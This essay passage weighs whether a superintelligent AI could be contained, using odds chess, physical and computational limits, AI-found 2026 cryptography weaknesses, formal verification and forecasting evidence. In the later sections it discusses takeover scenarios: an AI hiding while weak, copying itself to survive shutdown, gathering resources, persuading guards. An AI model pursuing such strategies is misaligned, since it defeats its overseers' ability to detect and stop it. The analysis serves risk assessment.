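The ordinary search won fewer games with 20,000 positions than with 800, because it used the extra calculation to answer perfect play, which it never faced. Against people online, Joshi's search raised the bots' strength by about 150 Elo points.

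This style can backfire against a strong opponent. The Lichess blog post *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains this with rock-paper-scissors. If you throw at random, nobody can exploit you, but you also gain nothing from an opponent who always throws rock. Always throwing paper beats that opponent but loses to someone who notices and switches to scissors. Similarly, Leela will retreat a knight to avoid a trade even when this worsens its position. An opponent of its own strength would probably punish the retreat, but most people don't.

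### A rook down in Jerusalem

The strongest engines used to struggle against grandmasters when they started without a knight. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) gives Komodo's combined score in three such matches as 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses. One of the new Leela networks then played the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at the same odds, with 15 minutes each plus 10 seconds a move, and won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2.

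In May 2025 Nakamura lost 14–2 to LeelaKnightOdds in blitz at knight odds, with 3 minutes each plus 2 seconds a move. His 12.5% score was good by comparison, since *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 games against the same version. About two months later he lost again at rook odds, 9.5–4.5.

These were fast games, and until recently most people would have expected a master with an extra rook and plenty of time to win easily. On 29 November 2025, 19 strong players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play Leela for cash prizes, with organisers able to watch for cheating. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed on up to a dozen boards at once. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that in 31 games without one of its rooks, Leela won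 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents' average rating was 2166, so its 71% score corresponds to a performance rating of 2321, roughly the level of a FIDE Master (two titles below grandmaster).

Nobody won with an accuracy below 97% on a Lichess scale that compares each move with Stockfish's choice, and some players lost with accuracies of 90–92%. Accuracy partly reflects the result, since a player who wins from a rook ahead can't have made many serious mistakes. Still, most of those who lost did so because Leela kept the positions complicated until they overlooked something, often when they were short of time.

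In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games against a Leela bot that gave up its queen for one of the opponent's knights. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so he allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating was over 2700, eventually won. He had a losing record on his first day but finished 20–14 ahead, and he said that practicing against Leela without its queen had helped. Kaufman then opened a similar challenge with both of Leela's knights missing, and again expected that winning would probably take a player of about Xiong's level.

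### What each handicap is worth

The bots' developers have estimated the rating a person needs to score 50% at each handicap. The blitz estimates for the knight, rook and queen date from March 2025, and some of the bots have improved since.

| What Leela gives up | Blitz (Lichess rating) | Classical (FIDE rating) |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3200 | 2600 |
| Rook | 3050 | 2400 |
| Queen for a knight | 2800 | – |
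| Queen | 2550 | – |
| Two knights | – | 2000 |

The columns use different scales, and Lichess blitz ratings run well above those of FIDE, the international chess federation. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, had a Lichess blitz rating of 3131 at the time, so the estimate implies that even he would have lost a blitz match at knight odds. The figure for two knights is the least certain, because it is based partly on five games in Jerusalem, three of them against young players who were probably stronger than their ratings.

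titotal's Lichess blitz rating was 1200. An amateur at that level could beat Stockfish easily with an extra queen, but the Leela bot breaks even without its queen against players rated some 1,350 points higher. titotal may have taken more time per move than blitz allows, which would account for part of the difference. Even so, the experiment badly underestimated how much an opponent can do without a queen, because the opponent wasn't built to play without one.

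The result also depends heavily on how much time the players have. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin beat Leela at knight odds in classical chess, with two wins, one loss and five draws. The next day, according to the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world rankings, lost to Leela 8.5–0.5 in blitz at the same odds. Playing without its queen in one-minute games against players with Lichess ratings above 3000, Leela won 338, drew 50 and lost 58.

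At rook odds, Leela's performance rating is 2909 in blitz against top-50 grandmasters and 2321 in classical games in Jerusalem. Leela moves quickly in both, so nearly all the extra time in a classical game goes to the human. By this estimate, that time is worth about 600 rating points.

### Who plays, and how seriously

Most of the games are casual games on Lichess, and they probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a forum post that graphs the results by handicap and rating, suggests that people often stop or choose a harder handicap once they start winning, while people who keep losing keep playing. Players may also copy Leela's fast play. One reader added that players resign early because the games are unrated and a rematch is always available.

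Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer, objected that blitz results prove little because players can too easily overlook something. Kaufman answered in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that titled players are hard to recruit for long games, where cheating is also harder to detect. He accepted that a bot's rating would be several hundred points lower at long time controls.

Draws distort the ratings in the other direction, making Leela look weaker than it is. Its search assumes the opponent is strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so if the opening goes badly, Leela will often repeat moves and accept a draw, even against someone it would probably have beaten. Weaker players take the draw while stronger ones play on, which is one reason Leela's performance rating in Jerusalem was higher against titled players (2417). The field there was also young and probably underrated, so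 the true figure may be higher.

Easy draws help a defender who only has to avoid losing. Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, who had a Lichess rating of 2082, posted three blitz draws against Leela at rook odds in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, a forum thread started by Kaufman (2025). He blocked the position with pawns and then, in the longer games, mostly moved his king back and forth between two squares. One game lasted 125 moves.

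### Trading down

The five players who won at rook odds in Jerusalem all simplified into winning endgames. Kaufman explains that Leela is better off behind by 9 to 8 in material than by 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is. Leela therefore avoids even trades, and the player with more material should look for them. A regular opponent of the queen-odds bot, with about 1,400 games against it, said he had learned that it can be worth giving back some of the extra material to reach an easily won endgame.

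With enough pieces missing, Leela lost even to a near-beginner. This reader of the forum post had played about 15 ordinary games of chess in their life and had lost several times to Leela without its queen. They then played Leela without its bishops and knights and won on about the ninth attempt. Leela had only a queen and two rooks besides its king and pawns, so a few trades left it with very little. The reader wrote that by the endgame Leela had so few possible moves that they could check each one for danger.

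Trading pieces had turned a game too complicated for the beginner to search into one where they could list the opponent's options. Chess had become more like tic-tac-toe, and Leela's skill no longer mattered much. The Go program KataGo learned something similar in training, according to its developer in the LessWrong discussion. In some practice games, one side gets up to eight times as much search as the other, and both sides are given this information. The side with less search learns to prefer simple positions, while the side with more learns to prefer positions where its opponent is more likely to make a mistake.

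So an extra queen is enough for Xiong, and two extra bishops and two extra knights are enough for a patient beginner. Miles's comparison is too strong if it means the starting position doesn't matter. But the handicap that people consider decisive has kept growing, and Kaufman wrote in 2025 that "we keep blowing by what we thought those limits were". The developers disproved the earlier estimates by building a better odds player and counting its wins, rather than by argument. Defenders can't safely run that kind of test with a hostile superintelligence.

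An advantage is also worth less to someone without the skill to use it well. titotal quotes Kaufman, who estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an International Master, 600 to a good club player and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. One reader of titotal's experiment thought that people deal with the real world about as well as a four-year-old plays their third game of chess. If that's right, humanity's armies and factories would help us much less than the extra queen helped titotal.

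### What isn't on the board

We can't tell from chess how far skill would make up for a lack of resources in a real conflict, because chess leaves out most of what makes such conflicts hard to judge. Both players see every piece and know every rule, and neither can invent a new kind of piece. titotal accepts that secret information, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side. An AI could also act many times while people were deciding on one response, whereas Leela has to wait for its opponent to move.

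Chess has only two players, but a real conflict would have many. The person with the extra rook commands all their pieces, and none of them can change sides as the Aztecs' subjects did when they joined Cortés. Having more players could also help the defenders, who might have AI systems of their own. titotal suggests that a less intelligent AI that cooperates with people might beat a smarter one that doesn't.

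Resources could also be far more unequal than in any game of odds chess. titotal imagines an AI that people catch early, while it still depends on them for electricity and faces all the world's armies. Even with superior intelligence, it would struggle to stop a missile already headed for its servers.

A reader replied that this assumes people catch the AI early, and that a capable AI wouldn't reveal itself when it was weakest. The players in Jerusalem knew from the first move that they were in a game, who their opponent was and that they were a rook ahead. Defenders who didn't know a conflict had begun would have no reason to simplify it, and the AI could use that time to acquire the resources it lacked.

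## Limits that are proven and limits that are only believed

The chess engine Leela can't move a rook diagonally, however well it plays. Critics of the uncontainability argument say any real adversary is limited in the same way, because no amount of intelligence lets it break a law of physics or do something a theorem rules out. This is their strongest point, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't dispute it.

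How much a limit on an adversary helps a defender depends partly on whether the limit is proven or only believed. A proven limit follows, under stated assumptions, from a mathematical proof or a very well tested physical law. Experts accept a believed limit because nobody has found a way past it. It also matters how far the limit is from what people can already do. The speed of light, for example, is too far above human running speed to affect a race.

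### Physical law

A signal needs at least a fifteenth of a second to reach the other side of the Earth, and no AI can shorten that. But people take about three times as long to react to a flash of light, so the delay won't help anyone trying to reach an off switch in time.

Conservation of energy is a little more useful. An AI needs energy to run, so cutting off its electricity stops it, unless it has copied itself elsewhere. But sunlight delivers thousands of times as much energy to the Earth as humanity uses, so an adversary could grow a great deal before reaching this limit.

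Energy also limits computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing one bit of information at room temperature gives off at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Today's chips use many thousands of times more per operation, so an AI that designed better ones could get far more computation out of the same power station. Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing bits, so a machine that never erased any could in principle avoid it.

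A physical limit can rule out an attack even when real machines operate far from that limit. Suppose an attacker tries to read an encrypted file by testing every possible key, and erases just one bit per key. For a 256-bit key, Landauer's minimum energy for the whole search is more than a trillion times what the Sun will give off in its lifetime. For a 128-bit key, it is roughly what the world uses in half a day. Real machines would need vastly more energy in both cases, but Landauer's limit alone rules out the search only for the 256-bit key.

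No law of physics rules out a shortcut, though. A cipher may have a weakness that lets the attacker skip nearly all the keys.

### A cipher with no shortcut

There can be no shortcut for breaking the cipher called the one-time pad. The sender combines the message with a random key as long as the message, and the receiver uses the same key to recover it. If an adversary intercepts six letters, one key turns them into ATTACK, another into DEFEND, and others into every other six-letter string. Every key is equally likely, so the intercepted letters give even a superintelligence no information about which message is the real one. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved this in the 1940s.

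People can reach this limit with pencil and paper if they keep the key secret and never use it twice. During the Second World War the Soviet Union printed some pages of its pads more than once, and American and British codebreakers eventually read parts of nearly 3,000 messages. Shannon's theorem still held, but the reused pages did not meet its conditions. An adversary could also photograph the pad or bribe whoever is holding it.

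Another of Shannon's theorems sets the highest rate at which anyone can send information reliably through a noisy channel, such as a radio link. By 2001 engineers had codes that came within about 1% of this limit in signal power. An AI could improve on those codes only slightly, although it could build a better radio.

One-time pads are impractical for most purposes, because two people have to exchange a secret key as long as everything they will ever send. Encryption on the internet uses short keys instead, and its safety depends on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

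### What a computer can't do quickly

For a few problems, such as sorting by comparison, there is a proof that every method needs at least a certain number of steps. A program that sorts n items only by comparing them in pairs has to tell n! possible orders apart. Each comparison has two outcomes, so in the worst case the program needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons, which is about 18.5 million for a million items. Merge sort, which dates from 1945, comes within 3% of this minimum, so no intelligence could reduce the number of comparisons much further.

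But a program doesn't have to compare the items. The pseudonymous writer Gwern points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that there are faster methods for particular kinds of data, such as numbers. If the items are exam marks from 0 to 100, a program can count how often each mark occurs, then write out each mark that many times, in order. This beats the limit without contradicting the proof, which only covers sorting by comparison.

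Most supposed limits on computation are unproven. People believe in them because clever researchers have long tried and failed to find faster methods. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems tested several of these limits.

### The Fourier transform

The Fourier transform takes N samples of a signal, such as a sound, and computes how much of each of N frequencies the signal contains. Doing this directly takes about N² operations. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), published by Cooley and Tukey in 1965, takes about N log N. For a million samples, that is about 20 million operations instead of a trillion. According to Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026), the FFT runs in every mobile phone and MRI scanner. This wide use gave many people reason to look for a faster method, but for over 50 years they reduced the number of operations only by constant factors.

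On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results, including a method for computing the Fourier transform in slightly fewer than N log N operations. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gave the new number of operations as N(log N)^0.9999999999999, where the number of 9s is approximate, and knew of no practical use for the method.

Another result in the release did the same for multiplying whole numbers. The school method takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. In 1971 Schönhage and Strassen found a much faster method and conjectured that n log n was possible. *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, by Harvey and van der Hoeven, confirmed this 50 years later. CNRS, van der Hoeven's employer, announced the result in *A faster method for multiplying very big numbers* and wrote that one problem remained, which was to prove that no quicker method exists. It turns out that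 nobody could have proved this, and nobody did.

Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, wrote that n log n had been "widely believed to be optimal". For numbers a trillion bits long, the proposed algorithm saves less than one part in 10⁵⁴, even ignoring its overheads. Harvey still considers the saving enormous because, for large enough numbers, it exceeds every improvement since 1971.

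On 24 November, OpenAI proved how many steps a linear circuit needs to compute the Fourier transform, where each step forms a weighted sum of two values the circuit already has. For N samples, it needs about N√(log N) steps. Known methods come arbitrarily close to this limit, and the proof shows that no linear circuit can do better. With a million samples, that is roughly 4.5 million steps where the FFT takes 20 million, so Maier puts the greatest possible saving at a factor of four or five. The proven limit is not far below the believed one that was broken in October.

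(The November theorem covers the Fourier transform and the multiplication of polynomials. It doesn't say how quickly anyone can multiply whole numbers.)

Jacques Morgenstern proved a restricted form of the old limit in 1973. He showed that N log N steps are necessary if no weight in the circuit is larger than one. His theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover the new circuits because they use larger weights. Anyone who remembered it as "the FFT is optimal" had forgotten the condition on the weights. The new theorem also depends on assumptions. It counts only weighted sums and leaves out the time spent moving data, which is most of the running time on a real computer.

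### Wrong in both directions

In late October, OpenAI disproved a similar belief about a problem called 3-SAT. In 3-SAT you get a list of conditions, each of the form "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and have to decide whether any combination of true and false meets them all. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations. The exponential time hypothesis of 1999 was that every method takes at least 2^(cn) time, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI found a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n.

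Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that those problems may be just as hard as before, but that this argument no longer holds. The new method also yields no new results for other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

No attacker has gained much from this so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or conditions, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

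Experts had been too optimistic about matrix multiplication. The usual method of multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ operations, and many experts were confident that somebody would eventually get this down to nearly n². According to *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), OpenAI has proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. If n is 10,000, that means about a billion operations, compared with the 100 million the optimists had hoped for. So mistaken beliefs about limits can also lead us to overestimate what an adversary could ever do.

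P ≠ NP, the best-known belief of this kind, still has no proof. It means roughly that for some problems, checking a solution is quick but finding one is not. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he had been 97% confident that P ≠ NP, dropped to 95% when the exponential time hypothesis was disproved, and rose to 96% when Anthropic and OpenAI proved a related statement about algebra. Even a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't make encryption safe, because it would show only that some cases of a problem are hard, and a cipher needs almost every key to be hard to find.

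### What AI found in cryptography

Cryptographers mostly rely on limits that are believed but not proven. They publish a design, experts attack it for years, and people start using it if the attacks fail. In 2026, AI systems began attacking designs too.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two findings. The more serious one concerned HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages that had survived two years of expert review. In about 60 hours, and for about $100,000, an unreleased model found an attack that cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The researcher supervising it wasn't an expert in that kind of cryptography. This was weak uncontainability, because the attack built on tools the field already had and the reviewers could have found it.

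The other finding concerned AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Its 128-bit version scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much margin the full one has. The model made the best attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. Its early runs had stopped on the assumption that such a well-studied cipher held nothing easy to find, and a researcher had to prompt it repeatedly to continue. Believed limits in general have this problem, because people who are sure of a limit stop testing it. The model found the result in a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to check it.

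In November Anthropic released results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind much of the new "post-quantum" cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, explains that scaling up some of these systems in a certain way would increase their resistance to quantum computers much more slowly than experts had thought.

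On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's cyber security agency had already confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in current use.

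| Finding | What it weakened | What it left unaffected |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK (July) | A signature method still under review | All systems in use, and the rival candidates |
| Seven-round AES (July) | A cut-down cipher that exists for research | The full cipher |
| Lattices (November) | A belief about how security grows with size | Current standards in practice, and systems built on unstructured lattices |
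| Unnamed algorithms (December) | Some cryptography now in use | The American post-quantum standards |

The two companies wrote that the December weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself and "have always existed", so the limit that users had relied on was never there. A defender listing possible attacks last year might well have ruled out "reads our encrypted traffic". For some systems that was a mistake, at least in principle, and the defender could not have detected it by observation. The companies say the public faces no immediate threat, and outsiders can't yet judge how serious the weaknesses are.

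They are moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards by mid-2027, and the American government wants others to hurry too. This is sensible, but it replaces one believed limit with another. The main new standards use the same kind of structured lattice that the November results concerned. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest versions with the new attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, so they are safe from the current attack, but CIRG expects it to improve. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that being able to switch algorithms quickly now matters more than trusting any one of them.

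### Safety by proof

If believed limits are this fragile, one response is to rely only on proven ones. *Provably Safe Systems*, a 2023 paper by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, proposes running powerful AI only on hardware and software that come with a mathematical proof that they meet stated safety requirements. An AI could write the program and find the proof, even if both were too complicated for people to follow. A short program that people do understand would then check the proof, and the hardware would not run anything that failed. Nobody would need to trust the AI or foresee its strategies, because no amount of intelligence can produce a valid proof of something that doesn't follow from the assumptions.

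A team in Australia did this on a small scale in 2009, when it finished proving that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification says. The core has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years. The amount of work used to be the obvious objection to proposals like Tegmark and Omohundro's, but that objection is much weaker now that an AI can write a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

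Andrew Dickson made a different objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), and it stands even if proofs become easy to produce. A proof is about symbols, so it applies to a model of the world, and it establishes something about the world itself only if the model is right. Suppose a machine makes DNA to order and must never produce a dangerous virus. You could prove that it will refuse every sequence on a list, but to prove that it will refuse every dangerous sequence, you would need exact rules for what a sequence does inside a human body, and nobody has them. Dickson adds that even with such rules, nobody could measure a body or a society precisely enough to use them, and in chaotic systems tiny measurement errors soon ruin a prediction.

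Models of computers can be wrong too. A proof about a program normally assumes that the memory holds whatever the program last stored there. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could change data in parts of a memory chip it had no permission to access, because neighbouring cells disturb each other electrically. Similarly, a proof that treated the transistors in the evolved clock circuit as simple switches would not have shown that the circuit worked as a radio.

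Dickson's objection seems right, but it is much stronger against some proofs than others. Proving that an AI will never harm anyone requires a model of nearly everything, while proving that a chip will run only approved programs requires a model of just that chip, which engineers can test thoroughly. A collection of modest guarantees like the second could remove many of an adversary's options without anyone having to list them. It wouldn't remove the options that lie outside the models, and an adversary that understood physics better than the designers would look for those first.

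### Does complexity keep AI weak?

Some critics think the difficulty of computation will itself stop AI from getting far ahead of people. The writer Ramez Naam points out that chemists get trillions of times more computing power per dollar than they did in the 1950s and still struggle to simulate molecules, because the work grows so steeply with the size of the problem. In Gwern's summary of the argument, most tasks that matter are like this, so even a much better thinker can handle only slightly larger problems. Solving them brings only slightly greater rewards, which make little difference in the long run, however many AIs there are.

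Naam applies it to AI that designs better AI. Suppose designing a mind of intelligence x takes x² units of work. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can do 2 units in the time the team does 1, so it can design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.4. This is about 70% of the AI's own intelligence, so the process stops.

The arithmetic understates what the AI could do, because by the same rule the team needed 4 units of work to build it. Given as much time as the team had, the AI could do 8 units and design a mind of intelligence √8, or about 2.8. The next generations would reach 3.4 and 3.7, eventually leveling off at 4. So Naam is right that steep difficulty can stop a runaway, but only if each generation gets the same time and the same hardware. Gwern disputes this assumption because a capable AI could obtain more computers.

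Gwern's main reply is that complexity results are mostly about finding perfect answers in the worst cases, which hardly anyone needs. People have found the shortest route through a set of 85,900 cities, although this is a standard example of a hard problem. For a world map of 1.9 million cities, they have found a route within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. Go and chess are also hard in the sense the critics mean, yet AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go. An agent can also change the problem, as warehouses do when they paint lines on the floor so that their robots don't need good vision.

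The premise that small advantages bring small rewards also looks doubtful, because a chess player whose moves are each slightly better than the opponent's will win most games. These arguments show only that complexity theory gives no reason to expect that AI won't become powerful, not that it will.

Encryption is the hardest case for Gwern's reply. A nearly correct key decrypts nothing and gives no hint that it was close, and designers choose problems that are hard for almost every key, so approximations and easy cases don't help. But attackers can avoid breaking the encryption. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed the US National Security Agency intercepting computers in the post to plant bugs, tapping the cables between data centres and obtaining keys through legal orders. Gwern concludes that the difficulty of the mathematics is often among the least important factors in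 a system's security.

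## Chaos and missing information as limits on planning

Even with unlimited computing power, an adversary could plan only with the information it had. If somebody tosses a fair coin in a locked room, a superintelligence outside knows no more about the result than you do. Some critics of the uncontainability argument think that much of the world is like this, and that a far better thinker would therefore soon run out of useful things to work out.

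### Twelve bounces

In pinball, a small gap in your information can quickly ruin a prediction, even though the rules are simple. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) considers a frictionless ball bouncing between three round disks. Each disk has radius R = 2 cm, and the gap between disks is L = 5 cm.

Suppose you are wrong about the ball's path by a tiny distance d. Because the disk is curved, the ball hits a part of the surface that faces a slightly different way, by an angle of at least d/R. The reflection doubles this angle, and the ball then travels at least a distance L before the next collision. By then you are wrong by at least

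d × 2L/R

which is 5d. Each collision multiplies the error by at least five, so N collisions multiply it by at least 5ᴺ.

An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ m wide. Over twelve collisions, an error of that size is multiplied by 5¹², or about 244 million, and grows to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so you can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk.

Better measurement extends the prediction only slightly. To predict one more collision, you have to cut the starting error to a fifth, so halving it adds only log 2 / log 5, or about 0.43, of a collision.

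| Starting error | Collisions before the error reaches 2.4 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2.0 |
| 1 thousandth of a millimetre | 6.3 |
| Width of an atom | 12.0 |
| Half the width of an atom | 12.4 |
| Quantum limit for an 80-gram ball | about 22 |

Heninger stops at 12 collisions, arguing that quantum mechanics prevents anyone from fixing the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom. For something as heavy as a steel ball, the quantum limit is actually roughly ten million times smaller, though in practice vibrating atoms in the disks would spoil the prediction well before that limit was reached. The mistake hardly matters, because ten million times more precision adds only about ten collisions.

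Chaos prevents some predictions but not others. Weather forecasts become useless after about ten days, but we can still predict that July in London will be warmer than January. A casino can't predict where a roulette ball will land, but it can predict its annual takings quite well.

### An apple on a webcam

Yudkowsky thinks people greatly overestimate how much data a good reasoner needs. His story *That Alien Message* (2008) is set in a world where the average IQ is 140. Stars start to flicker in a pattern that transmits one bit per second. Over a month and a half, they send about 4 million bits, which seem to be a picture of another universe. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals. People work out much of the physics behind them and eventually outwit the beings who sent them.

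Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. The theory might not be its leading one, but it would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

titotal, who is a computational physicist, replied that the frames don't contain the necessary information. When theories A and B compete to explain some data D, the rule for updating is

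odds of A against B after seeing D = odds before × P(D if A is true) / P(D if B is true)

If both theories predict the frames equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how long anyone thinks about the frames.

Many theories can explain the same pictures of a falling apple. Masses might attract each other, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. The pictures might also be fake. The apple and grass in titotal's illustrations were computer graphics, produced by software that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

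Such frames even make Newton's theory look unlikely, because two falling apples don't visibly move towards each other. The attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. To explain the fall by attraction, the AI would have to suppose that something about 10²⁵ times heavier than an apple was just out of view. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between ordinary objects in the 1790s, but he needed a 160 kg ball and a delicate balance shielded from draughts. The evidence for general relativity was even harder to get, and included a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

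Yudkowsky and titotal are partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner has unlimited computing power, considers every theory that a computer program can express, and gives shorter programs a higher starting probability. General relativity can be written briefly enough that it would be on the list. The spaceship might even lead the reasoner to it, since Einstein started from the observation that somebody in a closed cabin can't tell gravity from acceleration. titotal asks whether the reasoner could be confident enough in the theory to use it, and the reasoner couldn't be. A planner needs that confidence because it can't work out which machine to build from a long list of possible theories.

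The story supports titotal on this point. After the first picture, the world's best scientists worked for years and still had two rival theories. The first 128 bits of the second picture ruled out one of them.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to how much can be learned from one bit of information, which on average can rule out no more than half of the remaining probability. But he warns against assuming that a limit must be on a familiar scale, since even a supernova's power is limited. This warning is fair, because twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from a million.

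A real AI could read physics textbooks, so it would be much less constrained than the one in the example, as titotal agrees. The limit matters for facts that can't be determined from existing data, such as what an untested drug does to people.

### Rewriting yourself doesn't give you new data

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, applied similar reasoning to AI that improves itself. Bostrom had argued that an AI could make itself more intelligent, use the extra intelligence to make further improvements, and quickly become powerful enough to decide the world's future. Benthall replied that intelligence depends on prediction, and described an ideal predictor with Bayes' theorem:

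P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here H is a hypothesis, D is the data, and P(H) is the prior, the probability the predictor gave H before seeing the data.

Benthall considers four ways an AI could try to improve its predictions. It could calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are exact. It could calculate faster, up to the speed of its hardware. It couldn't improve its prior by thinking alone, since any good reason to change it would have to come from data. To get more data, it would have to interact with the world. Benthall concludes that an AI can't improve its predictions much by rewriting its own code, and that policymakers should worry more about who can store and access data.

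The argument shows that a limit exists but not how close anyone is to it. For most real problems, a perfect Bayesian calculation would take more computing than is possible, so existing systems use rough approximations and may be able to improve a great deal. An AI might also buy hardware and data. Benthall accepts that the argument isn't decisive. It works best against the idea that an AI could become all-knowing while cut off from the outside world.

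### Engineers and chief executives

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that extra intelligence helps least with long-range strategy. Prediction errors grow the further ahead you look, until the most sophisticated model does no better than a simple rule of thumb. A superior thinker therefore has a big advantage when planning days or months ahead, but very little when planning decades ahead. They expect AI to be much better as an engineer than as a chief executive, and they think a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers could compete with a company run entirely by AI.

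Their evidence includes the test scores of Swedish men entering the army. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored about 1.2 above, but earned only a third as much. This doesn't tell us much about superintelligence, because companies choose their bosses for many reasons and human scores cover a narrow range. In the same data, the heads of large companies had scored higher than the heads of small ones, as you'd expect if intelligence helped.

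One reader objected that an AI needs only one brilliant strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none does. That's true, but the AI would also have to predict which strategy would work.

### AI forecasters catch up

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turned this kind of argument into a testable prediction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think trained people are already close to the "irreducible error" in some tasks, the error that remains because the world itself is random. They predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

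In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the comparison used human forecasts from 2024 rather than current ones.

In a more recent comparison on the forecasting website Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

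So Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has held so far, but only narrowly, and the bots reached this level within about a year. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), calls this a great test case, because leveling off near the best humans would suggest a real ceiling, while further improvement would show that the ceiling was only a human one. He expects a decisive answer within about two years.

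Market prices give another hint about the limit on forecasting accuracy. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters, human or AI, had reliably beaten the prediction-market prices they were given, perhaps because the prices already contained nearly everything predictable. Prices can still miss something, though. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did worse than the market on its own, but combining its forecasts with the market's prices gave better forecasts than the prices alone.

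These tests mostly cover short-range questions. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes questions settled between January and May 2026, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The tests also mostly cover what will happen, whereas a planner has to predict what will happen *if* it does one thing instead of another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the abilities researchers still have to test. Barak and Edelman's claim about strategy over years is therefore largely untested.

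The evidence on persuasion is thinner. A reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about the people it was debating, was more persuasive than human debaters most of the time. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to earlier tests, in which people gave up at most a £20 bonus, which went to charity. The reply also mentions suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. These cases are a good reason to worry about vulnerable people, but they don't show whether an AI could talk a guard into opening a door more reliably than a skilled human could.

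### Steering instead of predicting

An agent that can see and respond to events as they happen doesn't need to predict very far ahead. Suppose you could measure the pinball's position to a tenth of a millimetre after every collision and give it a small push. You'd only have to predict one collision ahead, so your error would stay at about half a millimetre for as long as you kept playing.

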